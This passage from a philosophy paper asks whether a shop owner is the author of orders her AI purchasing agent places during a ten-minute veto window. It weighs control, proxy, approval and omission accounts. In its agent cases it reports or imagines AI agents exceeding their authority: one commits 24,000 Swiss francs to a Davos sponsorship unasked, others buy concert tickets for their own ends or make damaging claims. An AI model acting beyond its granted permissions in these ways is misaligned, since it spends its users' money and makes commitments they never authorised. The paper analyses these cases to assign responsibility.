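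This does not exclude the colleague. He receives the same notices, would cancel a bad order if he noticed one, and is as likely as Dana to notice it. On the capacity view, he ordered the mugs if she did. If he had deleted the app at 10.01, one fewer person would have ordered them, though nothing about the order would have changed. The same view also covers an intruder who has stolen Dana's password, reads her notices and is ready to cancel anything that might make her check the account, since he too could have stopped the order.

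We can reasonably single Dana out because the shop is hers, because she wrote the brief, or because the agent acts for her, but none of these grounds is the ability to stop the order. If we need them to choose among the people who had that ability, it is unclear what the ability itself contributes to making the order anyone's act.

Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) reach a similar conclusion about brain-computer interfaces in *Doing Things with Thoughts*. They suggest that a movement is a person's action only if she has starting control or process control over it. They then consider future devices that would leave her only a veto, and compare them with the many small hand movements we make during a conversation. We don't consciously start or steer these movements, though we could bring them under control at any time by attending to them. They conclude that "potential control is not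 enough", so such events are not actions, though they might be omissions.

They offer this as a suggestion about what they call a grey area, and support it mainly by comparison with automatic movements. But they accept that an action can include automatic movements. A man driving from Paris to Rome makes many of them on the way, and Steinert and colleagues say it would be strange to deny that the drive is an action. The obvious difference is that he intended to drive to Rome. Dana also intended to keep her shelves full, and whether that intention extends to 600 mugs depends on what she asked for, not on what she could cancel.

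Calling such events omissions also avoids the implausible conclusion that four parties placed one order in the mug case. Any number of people can fail to stop something, so Dana, her colleague, the hosting company and the bank may all have let the order through. Which of them, if any, must answer for that is a separate question.

### What the coasting driver is doing

The coasting driver remains the best evidence for the capacity view, and critics of this view have to explain why he seems to be driving even though he never touches the controls. The causal control view offers an explanation. It holds that a movement is a person's action only if she actually influences it as it unfolds. *Agentially Controlled Action* develops this idea from the work of three philosophers.

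Wayne Wu argues that action always requires attention. Someone reaching for a glass could use either hand and many grips, and attention allows her to select one. In an intentional action, her intention keeps directing her attention, because at every moment there are several ways to continue. Denis Buehler focuses on attention that a person's own goals direct, rather than attention that a loud noise captures. He locates this control in the executive system, which coordinates the mind's other subsystems. He attributes the executive system's work to the person because it has this role, though nobody attributes the respiratory system's work to her. He does not claim that controlling one's attention is necessary or sufficient for action. Chandra Sripada describes control as a series of decisions, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds, that people make before and during a movement.

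If these accounts are right, the coasting driver is less passive than he looks, because he watches the car's speed and direction, predicts where it is heading and keeps deciding that he doesn't need to brake. If his mind wandered or he closed his eyes, he would stop controlling the descent and so, on this view, stop acting. These accounts also imply that the climber who loosens his grip out of horror is not acting, because his trembling leaves him no chance to decide anything. They imply the same about ordinary breathing, which involves no decisions, though attending to a breath is enough to make it active.

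The verdict on the distracted driver is hard to accept. People often say that they drove home and remember nothing of the journey, and nobody takes this to mean that they stopped driving halfway. A defender of the view could say that they paid a little attention and later forgot doing so, which is plausible for a busy road but less so for a long, straight one.

Another difficulty is that the coasting driver's attention doesn't affect the car's path. The car would roll the same way if he had fallen asleep, so it is a stretch to speak of a causal influence on its movement. A passenger might watch the same bend and judge just as carefully that there is no need to brake, yet she is not driving, because she cannot reach the pedals. So in this example the causal control view still relies on the power to intervene, and adds that the person must be deciding, as things happen, whether to use it.

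### Dana watching, busy or asleep

On the causal control view, it matters what Dana was doing between 10.02 and 10.12. If the order came in the middle of the night while she was asleep, she neither attended to it nor decided anything, so it was not her act. The same is true if she was serving a customer with her phone in her coat. On the capacity view, whether the order was the sleeping Dana's act might depend on whether her phone was loud enough for the notice to wake her.

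Now suppose she checks every order. She opens the notice at 10.03, reads the figure, thinks about the storeroom and the Christmas trade, and lets the ten minutes run out. She is attending to the order, could intervene, and decides not to. If doing the same is enough for the coasting driver to count as driving, then she seems to count as ordering the mugs.

Two considerations support that conclusion. Once she reads the notice, whether the order stands depends on her judgement, as the car's reaching the bottom safely depends on the driver's. And unlike the pupil in the dual-control car, the software is not a person who might have a better claim to the act, so if anyone ordered the mugs, it seems to be the person who looked at the order and let it through. One might object that her attention is a separate mental act, which is hers but does not make the order hers. A defender can answer that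 the coasting driver's attention must be part of his driving, because he stops driving once it lapses. But anyone who thinks the distracted driver is still driving will reject that answer.

Paying attention and being ready to intervene do not generally give people authorship of what they watch. A lifeguard watches swimmers, could pull any of them out, and keeps judging that none needs help. He is guarding them, but the swimming is theirs. The same holds when there is nobody else to claim the act. Suppose a gardener sits beside an open water barrel in a storm, able to put the lid on at any moment and deciding each minute to leave it off. He lets the barrel fill, and if he put it there to catch the rain, he is also collecting rainwater, but he does not make it rain.

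Public discussion of driver assistance also separates supervising a manoeuvre from performing it. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, discusses draft international rules under which a car could change lanes without its driver's consent while she supervised with her hands off the wheel. He notes that she would remain responsible for a collision even though she did not make the manoeuvre herself. Mütze writes as a road-safety expert and is not arguing about action, but his description is a natural one. It treats even an attentive supervisor as answerable for what another system did.

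The timing of Dana's attention makes the case against her authorship stronger than the lifeguard example alone suggests. In Wu's account, attention matters because it selects one way of acting from many. By the time Dana reads the notice, the software has finished selecting, and she decides only whether the order stands. The checking and the decision are plainly hers, but it is less clear that the decision makes her the author of choices that were complete before she looked.

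Someone who thinks the action is hers might say that this puts too much weight on detail, since a manager who approves a purchase has not chosen every item on the list either. That comparison depends on what approving involves and on whether silence can count as approval. The case of the coasting driver cannot settle either question, because his next decision could always affect the rest of the descent, so he is doing more than judging something already finished.

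Dana's position would be closer to his if she could watch the agent compare suppliers, rule out one she distrusts, or lower the quantity before the agent placed the order. Her watching could then shape the order, but she would have process control as well as a veto.

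## Attribution through instruction, intention and approval

On a rival account of authorship, an output is a person's act because she started the process in order to get results of that kind, whether or not she could have stopped it afterwards. What Dana did on Tuesday may then matter less than what she did in the spring, when she wrote the brief and switched the agent on to buy stock for her.

### Acts that nobody can call back

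An outcome can be a person's own doing even if they have no power to stop it. A woman who throws a dart cannot control it once she lets go, but if it hits the bullseye, she has hit the bullseye. A man who posts his letter of resignation cannot get it back, and strangers deliver it, but he is the one who resigns. Similarly, if Dana typed an order for 60 white mugs into a system with no cancel button, nobody would doubt that she had ordered them.

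A capacity theorist can reply that a person needs the power to intervene only while she is moving. The thrower could have stopped her arm, and the man could have kept hold of the envelope. This reply protects Frankfurt's account of bodily movement, but it does not help to base Dana's authorship on the ten minutes after the notice. If the dart's flight is the thrower's doing because of the throw, then the mug order is Dana's doing, if at all, because of something she did before the agent chose the mugs.

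In *Unavoidable Actions*, Capes argues that some actions are unavoidable even at the moment of acting. In one example, a mother rushes into a burning house to save her two children. She wants to go in, intends to do so at once, and has no motive for holding back. She would need such a motive to refrain intentionally, and Capes asks us to suppose that nothing in the situation could give her one in time. She therefore cannot intentionally refrain, just as a student cannot finish an assignment tonight if the one book he needs is out on loan. Capes adds a guardian angel who clears the toys from her path, so that she cannot fail by accident either. She cannot avoid going in, but going in is plainly something she does.

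Helen Steward would answer that the mother still settles the details, such as which foot she puts first. Capes replies with a driver who slams on the brakes when a child runs into the road. He brakes intentionally and for a reason, but he has no time to settle anything about how he does it. The argument depends on the claim that a person can be stuck with her motives for a while, which is plausible over a few seconds. (Capes remarks that for five dollars he could not bring himself to jump from a tenth-storey window within the next minute.)

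Capes concedes that the mother keeps a general ability to refrain, meaning the knowledge and skill to do so, and that action may require this ability. But a general ability is so easy to have that it can't distinguish a person's acts from other events. Capes gives the example of a concert pianist who, in this sense, can still play while asleep. Dana can cancel orders in the same sense while she is asleep.

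### How far an intention reaches

The man who posts his resignation letter resigns because he meant to do so by posting it. Dana also meant to do something when she switched the agent on, so the question is how far her intention covers what happened next.

Like Davidson, Elizabeth Anscombe held that an act is intentional only under some descriptions. Dana's switching on the agent was intentional under the description "keeping the shelves full" but not under the description "buying 600 mugs". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this intuition into a test for assessing AI systems, though several of its examples are about people. Roughly, someone intended an outcome if she would have been just as content with a different action, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys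 Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

Dana could have left the agent switched off. If the shelves had been sure to stay full without it, she would have had little reason to use it, so she intended to keep them full. If 600 mugs had been sure to arrive without it, she would have wanted to use it just as much, so she did not intend the 600 mugs. That alone doesn't show that she isn't the author of that outcome, since Bob destroyed Alice's car whether or not he meant to. But Bob knew the car would burn, and his fire spread without anything choosing what to burn next.

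Michael Bratman's planning theory helps with this choice. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) draws on it to analyse harms caused by AI agents. For Bratman, a plan is a commitment that extends over time, rules out some options and guides the smaller intentions the planner forms later. Someone who plans to catch the eight o'clock train may not have decided which seat to take, but she cannot also plan to be at a concert across town at eight. Dana's brief was a plan of this sort. It settled the purpose, the budget and a preference for quick delivery, but left the goods, quantities and suppliers open.

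Ordinarily, the person who makes a plan works out the steps herself. Ward and colleagues hold that a person who intends an end also intends the steps that serve it, so a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans. That principle covers steps the planner has in mind. Dana never considered buying from the new supplier, so her intention to keep the shelves full doesn't show that she intended to buy from that supplier. At most, she intended the general kind of step, that the agent would choose some stock and buy it.

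How a result comes about matters as well as the result, as in Davidson's case of the wild pigs. But when Dana delegates, she deliberately leaves most of the steps open, so an order can happen in a way she never thought of and still come about as planned. The only exception is an order that bypasses the arrangement she made, for instance because a software fault repeats another shop's order in her account.

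### Acting through someone else

People routinely act through others without knowing the particular choices they make. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, studies cases in which one person's action counts as another person doing something. If an investor gives someone a power of attorney over her portfolio and leaves the choices to him, she buys and sells shares when he trades for her. In Ludwig's view, she is intentionally managing her investments, but she does not intentionally buy the particular shares he picks.

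The purchases are hers because she authorized him to act for her. She gave him the role, and the people he deals with accept that he holds it. Ludwig contrasts this with a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's assets. The guardian acts for the child, but we do not say that the child buys and sells, because the child never authorized anyone. Even if the court let the child block any sale within ten minutes, it would be odd to say that the child sold the shares whenever he let the ten minutes pass. Ludwig also describes the opposite case, in which a group gives an outsider the power to appoint its representatives and no longer controls the appointments. The members are still agents of what the representatives do, because the power came from them. On this account, authorization can make an act one's own without a veto, but a veto alone does not seem to be enough.

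Some verbs apply only to the person who performs the action. Ludwig points out that you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it. "Order" can also apply to the person who gave the instruction, so a shopkeeper who has told her assistant to order mugs can say that she has ordered mugs. But if the assistant compared the suppliers, she cannot say that she compared them.

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, sets a stricter condition. He divides a proxy's act into two events, the principal's authorization and the proxy's execution, and holds that the principal is the author only if the proxy stays within the power granted. Even then, the principal may be the author only under a general description. If a company tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy and the spokesperson does so in insulting language, the company announced the policy, but the insults may not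 be attributable to it. By Ludwig's account, Dana bought 600 mugs, though not intentionally. On Garcia-Godinez's account, one could attribute the restocking of the shop to her, but not the purchase of 600 mugs.

Dana's agent is probably not a proxy, though. Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez both require that a proxy accept its role, and Garcia-Godinez adds that a dog cannot be its owner's proxy because nobody can authorize a dog to do anything. Software that places orders is more involved in the shop's business than a dog is, but it takes on no obligations. Promises and statements commit a speaker to a listener, and *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as someone's proxies does not supply a person who answers for those commitments. A purchase order is partly a promise to pay, so the same worry applies to Dana's supplier.

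If the software is not a proxy, it is an instrument, like the postal service that carries the letter, and Dana's authorship still depends on what she set it to do. The two models differ mainly when something goes badly wrong. A proxy who exceeds his authority becomes the author of what he does. If an instrument malfunctions, the result is either something the user did by accident or an event that was no one's action.

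### Four orders by the same agent

Suppose Dana types "60 white mugs from Hartley's" and the agent places exactly that order. She chose the goods, the number and the supplier, and if she had typed 48, the agent would have ordered 48. The order is therefore hers, just as it would be if she had filled in the form herself.

Later in the week, the agent detects that tea towels are running low and, without Dana's knowledge, buys 50 from a firm that delivers in four days. If a friend asked whether she had ordered tea towels, she might answer "I expect so" or "the system did", and neither would be a lie. She is in the same position as the investor: she is intentionally keeping the shop stocked and has bought tea towels, but she did not intentionally buy these ones.

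The agent then buys bowls from a supplier that Dana refuses to deal with because of how it treats its workers, which she never mentioned in the brief. Yao examines a similar case from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorized the goal, but Yao argues that a general request for access does not authorize a five-figure commitment.

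Dana's bowls are harder to classify, because they cost no more than usual and her objection to the supplier was not in the brief. She authorized the order without intending it, and anyone who knew her would have stopped it. It seems fairest to say that she bought from that supplier unintentionally, as someone might who did not recognise its name on a price list. If she had put the ban in the brief, the agent would have exceeded its authority, and the case for calling the purchase hers would be much weaker.

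Finally, the agent spends £90 of the shop's money on two concert tickets. Nothing in the brief leads to this purchase. Ludwig notes that, in a very broad sense, a person is the agent of any event her actions cause, and Dana helped cause the purchase by switching the agent on. But in that sense she is also the agent of whatever the warehouse staff do to pack her tea towels. If authorship means more than being one of the causes, she did not buy the tickets.

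Dana had ten minutes to cancel each of these orders with the same button. If the mugs from Hartley's are her doing and the concert tickets are not, her ability to cancel cannot explain the difference.

Yao proposes sorting such cases by examining the record of what the agent did. The test is whether the record contains a goal that a person set, whether a chain of ordinary means and ends connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step fell within the permissions granted, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, such as a large payment, without confirmation. If the goal and the chain are both present, an unauthorized step is a bad means to the person's own end. If the chain is missing, the agent has substituted its own end, which Yao compares to an employee abandoning his employer's business for a private errand. The test applies to each step separately, because an agent can begin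 a job within its task and finish it outside. Yao claims only that the software behaves enough like a planning partner for people to trust it as one, not that it shares the user's intentions.

Yao's scheme is meant to divide legal liability between users and developers, and only some of its five considerations (control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the task) bear on authorship. Authorization and deviation do, and control over the means bears on whether the particular choices were the person's. How far Dana relied on the agent's judgement, and whether she could have foreseen a bad order, affect whether she is to blame.

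The order for 600 mugs falls between the tea towels and the bowls. Mugs are stock and they fill shelves, but at 40 a month they would last the shop fifteen months. If the order broke the monthly budget, the agent did what the brief forbade. If the order stayed within the budget, the agent followed the wording of the brief but missed its point, and Dana bought the mugs unintentionally, in the same sense that she bought from the supplier she disapproves of. The case also shows a weakness in Yao's test. Almost any purchase of goods can be linked to a goal as loose as "keep the shelves full", so the vaguer the instruction, the more the person appears to have authorized.

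### Approval as a starting command

Under an approval rule, Dana gets a second chance to start an order. Maslen and Rainey divide the command that starts an action into the signal to begin and the selection of what to do. In ordinary action these go together, since nobody can tell herself to act without selecting what to do, but devices can separate them. When a phone suggests words for a text message, the software does some of the selecting, but the writer can see the draft, and nothing reaches the other person until she presses "send".

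Pressing "approve" works in the same way. If Dana reads a draft order for 600 mugs and approves it, she orders 600 mugs, although she chose neither the number nor the supplier. A manager who signs off a purchasing list likewise makes it his own command, even if he didn't pick the items. Under a veto rule, by contrast, Dana reads a notice and the order goes ahead without any signal from her.

But people often approve things they have not read. Ludwig remarks that one can accept a contract without reading the fine print, and the same seems true here. If Dana knows that the message is an order from her agent and approves it without opening it, she has told the agent to place that order, whatever it is. She has intentionally placed an order, but she has not intentionally bought 600 mugs. Her approval does not count as a command to buy if she pressed the button while trying to silence an alarm,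 or if nothing on the screen showed that pressing it would spend money. If the message described 60 mugs and the agent then bought 600, she commanded an order for only 60. And if she approves everything out of habit, each approval adds very little to the general authority she gave the agent in the spring.

Yao treats a user's decision to put an agent into autonomous mode as a real choice that may count against the user later, but denies that this single advance approval covers everything the agent then does. For example, letting an agent send replies on its own does not give it permission to invent damaging claims about a third party.

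Silence can sometimes be approval too. When a chairwoman announces that the minutes will stand unless someone objects, the members who hear her and say nothing have accepted them, because they know both the convention and the minutes. Dana knew the convention, since she chose the ten-minute rule, but at 10.05 she did not know there was an order for mugs, so her silence expressed no view of it. That leaves only her earlier agreement to let orders through unless she objected, which is part of what she authorized in the spring.

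### Intentions that are hazy until the words exist

These arguments assume that the user has an intention to compare with the output. Maslen and Rainey doubt that this is always true of speech. A wheelchair user who wants to reach the other side of the room can tell whether she has got there. A speaker usually starts with what Maslen and Rainey call a hazy intention, such as a wish to agree or to object, and finds the words as she goes. If a speech device produces a sentence its user did not plan, she may have no fully formed sentence in mind to check it against.

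They therefore separate ownership of speech from its accuracy. A device might voice an intrusive thought word for word, and the user could rightly disown it. Conversely, people accept words they did not produce, as when they tell a friend that he has put it better than they could. On their account, a user owns an utterance if, on critical reflection and knowing that the device had shaped it, she would endorse it as fitting her lasting values, desires and beliefs. If it does not fit them, she can still own it provided she could give other reasons for endorsing it. They offer this only as a sketch, and they mean it as an account of what ownership is, not as a procedure for verifying a patient's wishes. (Garcia-Godinez uses "ownership" for something else, the relation of an employer who bears the consequences of an employee's act.)

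Ownership in this sense cannot be authorship, since a person might endorse a sentence in a book by someone who died before she was born. It also doesn't settle responsibility. Maslen and Rainey argue that a user who knows her device sometimes makes errors may be to blame for letting it produce a hurtful remark, without being to blame for the remark's particular content. Similarly, Dana might be at fault for running an agent that buys too much, without the choice of 600 mugs reflecting anything about her.

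Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, adds that experienced users may give a device inputs that do not match what they mean. If a device renders certain sounds badly, a user might learn to imagine saying "Lettuce no watch youth ink" so that listeners hear a request for their opinion. She would choose those words because of how the device renders them. Rainey uses endorsement to check whether she stands by the utterance, including how others have understood it. Dana's instructions to her shop's agent could also differ from what she means. If she learns that the agent always overbuys, she might write "keep 20 mugs in stock" because she wants 40. Someone who judged her intention from the literal instruction would then mistake a correct order for an error.

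### Feeling in charge

People usually feel that their own acts come from them, but this feeling can mislead them about who did what. Maslen and Rainey cite evidence that users of a brain-controlled robotic arm can feel estranged from a movement even when they are satisfied that the arm did what they intended. Conversely, someone who hears her synthetic voice complete a sentence may experience the words as her own, although the device's language model supplied them.

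The legal scholar Nita Farahany argued in 2011 that a person acts freely only if she identifies with the action and informed observers would also connect it with her. Maslen and Rainey accept that a missing sense of agency is a reason to investigate, but not that it settles the matter, because a person might knowingly control a device and still feel detached from what it does. Attribution then depends on how the action came about and what the person knew. Dana may feel thoroughly in charge as she watches the ten-minute countdown on her phone, but watching it doesn't make the order hers. Signing a paper form her assistant has filled in does, even if she doesn't feel in charge at all.

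### Letting an output stand

Suppose Dana first hears of the mugs on Thursday, when the boxes arrive. She is briefly annoyed, then decides to keep them for the Christmas trade. She now wants the mugs, and may say that 600 was the right number all along. If she would endorse the order on reflection, it comes to represent her wishes. It is harder to say whether it also becomes something she did.

Later acceptance matters a great deal for some outputs. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. If Dana's agent sends a customer a message promising a refund, and Dana reads it and tells the customer that she stands by it, the customer has her promise. But she makes that promise only when she tells the customer, and doing so does not change who wrote the original message,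 just as a minister who adopts an official's statement does not become its writer.

Under the doctrine of ratification, the law can treat a person who later accepts a deal as bound by it from the start. That settles who owes what, but it need not describe what happened when the order was placed. The agent chose the mugs and the order became final on Tuesday, two days before Dana knew of it, so her decision on Thursday cannot have been part of placing it. She decided on Thursday to keep the mugs, and she is fully answerable for that.

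Dana's approval afterwards is also weak evidence of what she intended beforehand. Maslen and Rainey observe that people sometimes learn what they think from hearing themselves say it, and that a device that supplies the words may in effect suggest the thought. Similarly, Dana could come to believe she had always wanted a large stock of mugs because she now has one and it is selling well.

Future orders are different. If Dana sees that the agent has begun to buy in bulk from the new supplier, understands that it will continue unless she says otherwise, and leaves the brief as it is, she has filled in a part of her plan that she had left open. The next bulk order falls within what she knowingly set the agent to do. This is clearer still if she knows that the agent treats every order she doesn't cancel as a sign of what she wants, because keeping quiet is then one way she instructs it.

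## Failing to stop as an omission

Even if Dana gave no instruction by staying silent, she may have failed to do something she ought to have done. Steinert and colleagues suggested that events a person could only have vetoed might be her omissions, and people are often to blame for their omissions. A father who forgets to collect his son from school owes him an explanation, even though he did nothing to him. On this approach, the software placed the order for 600 mugs, and Dana has to answer for letting it through.

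### Refraining, forgetting and never noticing

Some philosophers use "omission" more broadly than others. On Fischer's very broad use, a person omits whatever she doesn't do, so everyone is now omitting to stop the Earth's rotation. Ordinary speech is narrower. Nelkin and Rickless, in *Omissions*, a review of Randolph Clarke's 2014 book of that name, report his view that a person omits to do something only if some norm, standard or ideal calls for her to do it. A promise can create such a norm. On the narrow use, Dana omits nothing when she doesn't cancel a sensible order for 40 mugs, because nothing calls for her to cancel it. The capacity view, by contrast, would make her the author of sensible and foolish orders alike.

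Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, distinguishes ways of failing to act by what goes on in the person's mind. Dana might open the notice, see the figure and let the ten minutes run because her partner will bear the loss. She then refrains, which means she intentionally omits to cancel. She need not have decided to, since an intention not to act can come to someone without a decision, as a walker may reach for a sprig of berries without having decided to. Or she might read the notice, plan to cancel once she has served a customer, and forget, like Clarke's man who means to buy milk on his way home and doesn't. Or she might never look at her phone, and so never think of cancelling. Clarke also describes a novice surgeon who intends to make a cut at once but for a moment fails to do it. Dana would be like the surgeon if she held her thumb over the button, meaning to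 cancel, but couldn't bring herself to admit that the agent had been a mistake.

If she refrained, she can be to blame for the decision itself. If she forgot or never looked, many philosophers think that any blame must go back to something she did earlier, such as leaving her phone in her coat. Clarke doubts that it always must. He suggests that a person may be directly responsible for not buying the milk if nothing improper made him forget, he still had the power to intend to buy it, and he could have bought it had he so intended. He does not claim that the person is directly responsible for the forgetting itself. (When a person is to blame for not knowing something is a question of its own.)

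Fischer and Ravizza hold that a simple omission consists in whatever the person's body is doing at the time. Dana's failure to cancel would then be her serving the customer, so her omission might seem to be an action. Clarke gives good reasons to resist this view. Suppose you promised to swim in the sea at noon but go hiking instead. If your failure to swim were your hike, it would be taking place on a mountain. And if you met a bear at noon and ran, the bear would have caused you not to swim, although you had already given up the swim.

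Clarke concludes that most omissions are absences of actions, and that an absence is not a further thing in the world. On this view, Dana, a customer and a till are present at 10.05, but Dana's not cancelling is not another thing alongside them. He allows exceptions. In an example that Nelkin and Rickless report, a police officer holds her arm down so that she won't fire at a young person who is running away. She is exercising control over her arm, and Dana is likewise exercising control if she deliberately holds her thumb still. But her action is then holding her thumb still, and it takes a further argument to show that she is also ordering mugs.

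### Placing an order and letting one through

Many people think it worse to do harm than to allow it. Lichtenberg (1982) asks whether doing nothing is sometimes as bad as doing something bad, and notes that the question bears on euthanasia and the conduct of war. In Dana's case, it bears on how much she has to give up to spare her partner the loss. She can't excuse placing a ruinous order herself by saying that she would otherwise have lost a good sale. But if she only fails to stop such an order, saving the sale is some excuse, and helping a customer who has fainted on the shop floor is a strong one.

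The distinction between doing and allowing doesn't exactly match the one between acting and omitting, and Clarke devotes a chapter of his book to separating omission from allowing. Dana can allow an order by doing something, such as switching off her notices to get a quiet morning. And some failures to act are part of something the person is doing. If a driver sees a pedestrian ahead, doesn't brake and runs him over, we wouldn't say that the driver merely let the car do it, because his not braking is part of how he drives.

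Dana is in the driver's position only if she was already ordering when she failed to cancel, and that depends on what she had set the agent to do. If she had told it to buy 600 mugs, she would have failed to take back her own order. If it had bought concert tickets, which nothing in her brief called for, she would only have let the purchase through. Even then, she would have more reason to stop it than a bystander would, because she brought the agent into the shop. Similarly, a dog's owner has more reason than a passer-by to call it off, even though the bite is the dog's act.

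Persson (2002), in *Två handling/underlåtelseparadoxer* ("Two act/omission paradoxes"), describes a harder case, in which the process you could stop is in your own body. Your finger goes into a spasm that will fire a gun and kill a man called Vic. You know you can stop the spasm, and you decide not to. Persson says you let yourself kill Vic, so you both allow his death and kill him. He also considers the objection that your finger pulled the trigger and you did not, because the pulling was not intentional under any description. If that objection has any force for a person's own finger, it has more for software that runs on another company's computers.

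### Which of the people who could have stopped it?

Calling Dana's failure to cancel an omission does not yet show how it is connected to the mugs' arrival. If it helped to cause their arrival because they would not have come had she cancelled, then too many other omissions count as causes as well. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something without Causing It*, gives the usual example, in which someone promises to water a plant, doesn't, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so if failing to prevent a death is enough to cause it, the Queen helped to kill the plant. By the same reasoning, Dana, her colleague, the hosting company and the bank all caused the purchase, since any of them could have stopped it. That is less absurd than saying that all four placed the order, but it does not help Dana's partner decide whom to complain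 to.

A popular view is that norms settle which absences count as causes. If a plant dies because nobody watered it, the person who promised to water it broke a norm and the Queen did not, so on this view only the first failure caused the death. *Absence and Abnormality*, which names Judith Jarvis Thomson and Sarah McGrath among those who have held this view, argues against two versions of it. Its counterexamples are mechanisms that work by double prevention, in which something happens because whatever was preventing it has been removed. A simple case would be a spring-loaded door that opens when a catch slides back. The absence of the catch seems to explain the opening, but no norm required the catch to stay, and its sliding back is not abnormal.

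If that is right, norms do not determine what causes what. They may still determine who is responsible, and we need them to do this even when people know exactly what they are failing to do. Nobody is responsible for every bad event they could help to prevent if they only wanted to, and Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024) observe in *Agency without Action* that there are a great many of these.

The four parties in the shop example all have the same power to stop the order, but their responsibility for not stopping it depends on their duties. Dana told her partner that she would keep an eye on the orders, so she should have cancelled this one. Her colleague can press the same cancel button, but whether he omitted anything depends on whether watching the orders is part of his job. If he and Dana had agreed that he would cover Tuesday mornings, he would be mainly to blame. The bank's duty is to look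 out for fraud, so it did nothing wrong by letting through an order for 600 mugs that a customer's own system placed. If a thief had placed the order, the bank might have failed in its duty and Dana might not have. The hosting company would be in the wrong if an attack on its servers had made the agent malfunction.

The ability to stop an agent therefore matters less on an omission account than on the capacity view. Nobody has a duty to stop an agent she can't stop, but the ability doesn't settle which of the people who could have stopped it had a duty to. Sometimes, though, being able to prevent a harm is most of what gives a person the duty to prevent it. A stranger on a beach ought to help a drowning child because he is there and can swim. If the agent had ordered heaters that were known to catch fire, anyone who saw the notice and had a stop button ought to have pressed it, whoever's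 shift it was. Ordering too many mugs is not that serious, so here the duty must come from a role or an agreement.

Relying on norms also makes the account as vague as the norms are. Nelkin and Rickless point out that Clarke leaves open whether, for instance, a mere habit can be enough for an omission. Suppose nobody asked Dana's colleague to check the orders, but he has done so every morning for a year and everyone now counts on it. If he doesn't check on Tuesday, it is hard to say whether he has omitted to check or has just stopped doing a favour.

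### The sharks and the dead button

In the cases so far, the stop button has worked. Fischer and Ravizza's best-known example concerns a man whose help would have been useless. John is on a beach when he sees a child struggling in the sea. He thinks a rescue would be easy but chooses not to make the effort, and the child drowns. He does not know that sharks between him and the child would have eaten him if he had swum out. Fischer and Ravizza judge that John may be to blame for his decision and for not trying, but that he isn't responsible for not saving the child.

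Now suppose that an overnight update has disconnected Dana's cancel button and the switch that halts the agent, but her screen looks the same. At 10.03 she reads the notice, remembers that her partner will bear the loss, and lets the order run. If John is not responsible for not saving the child, Dana is not responsible for not preventing the purchase. Her partner can hold the decision against her, and he learns as much about her from it as he would have if the button had worked. But he can't hold the loss against her, at least not on the ground that she failed to prevent it. Fischer retells a similar example from Alison McIntyre, in which a forest ranger decides not to start a backfire to stop a forest fire. He thinks he could start one, unaware that his fuel tank has leaked dry and his matches are lying in a puddle.

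The excuse covers Dana only if there was no other way to stop the order that she could have been expected to use, such as ringing the supplier. It also doesn't cover someone who deliberately made herself unable to act. Clarke discusses a case of Sartorio's in which a person releases sharks into the water so that nobody can rescue a drowning child, and the next day stands by while a child drowns. He may be responsible for not saving the child even though he could not have saved the child that day. Dana's case would be similar if she had disabled the buttons herself on Monday.

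It may seem odd that the wiring of a button Dana never touched should make a difference, since she has the same thoughts and makes the same movements whether or not the button works. Graham (2018) uses a similar pair of cases against Sartorio, who holds that a person's control depends entirely on the actual causes of her behaviour. In both cases someone fails to call the police, but the phones work in only one. He is in control of his failure only when the phones work, yet the events leading up to it seem the same in both cases. Sartorio replies that the causes do differ, because omissions can be causes and which omissions caused what differs between the two cases. Her reply preserves the principle only for those who accept that absences can be causes.

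### Does inability excuse omissions but not actions?

Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones suggested that being unable to do otherwise doesn't always excuse someone who acts. A companion to the shark story has the same structure as Frankfurt's. Matthew swims out and rescues a child of his own accord, and he deserves credit for the rescue even though, unknown to him, a monitor would have forced him to do it if he had seriously considered leaving. In *Responsibility and Failure*, Fischer compared Matthew with John and defended a "basic asymmetry", on which a person can be responsible for an action he could not have avoided, but not for failing to do something he could not have done.

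Frankfurt agreed in a 1994 reply that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, but denied that the impossibility of a rescue explains why. To show this, he changed the story. In Clarke's version of the change, called "Sloth", there are no sharks, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have stopped him from forming any intention to save the child if he had seriously considered it. John never does, so the monitor never has to intervene. John could not have saved the child in this story either, but most people who consider it think he is responsible for not doing so, and if they are right, the asymmetry disappears.

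Clarke proposes a condition that fits both verdicts. A person is responsible for omitting to do something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to, unless she is herself responsible for the fact that she would not have been able to. John doesn't meet this condition in the sharks case, because the sharks would have stopped him from saving the child even if he had intended to. He does meet it in the monitor case, because the monitor would have interfered with the intention itself, and if he had somehow formed it, nothing would have stopped him. Dana with the dead button is like John with the sharks. She would be like John with the monitor if her button worked but someone stood ready to keep her from forming the intention to cancel.

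Fischer and Ravizza later gave up the asymmetry as well, holding that responsibility for both actions and omissions requires reasons-responsive control and never the ability to do otherwise. They apply two tests to an omission with consequences in the world. The person must have reasons-responsive control over her own conduct, and the outcome must be sensitive to that conduct, meaning that a different bodily movement would have led to a different result. For the second test, they ignore any event that did not happen but would have triggered the same outcome. John among the sharks passes the first test but fails the second, since the child drowns whether he swims or not. John in "Sloth" passes both.

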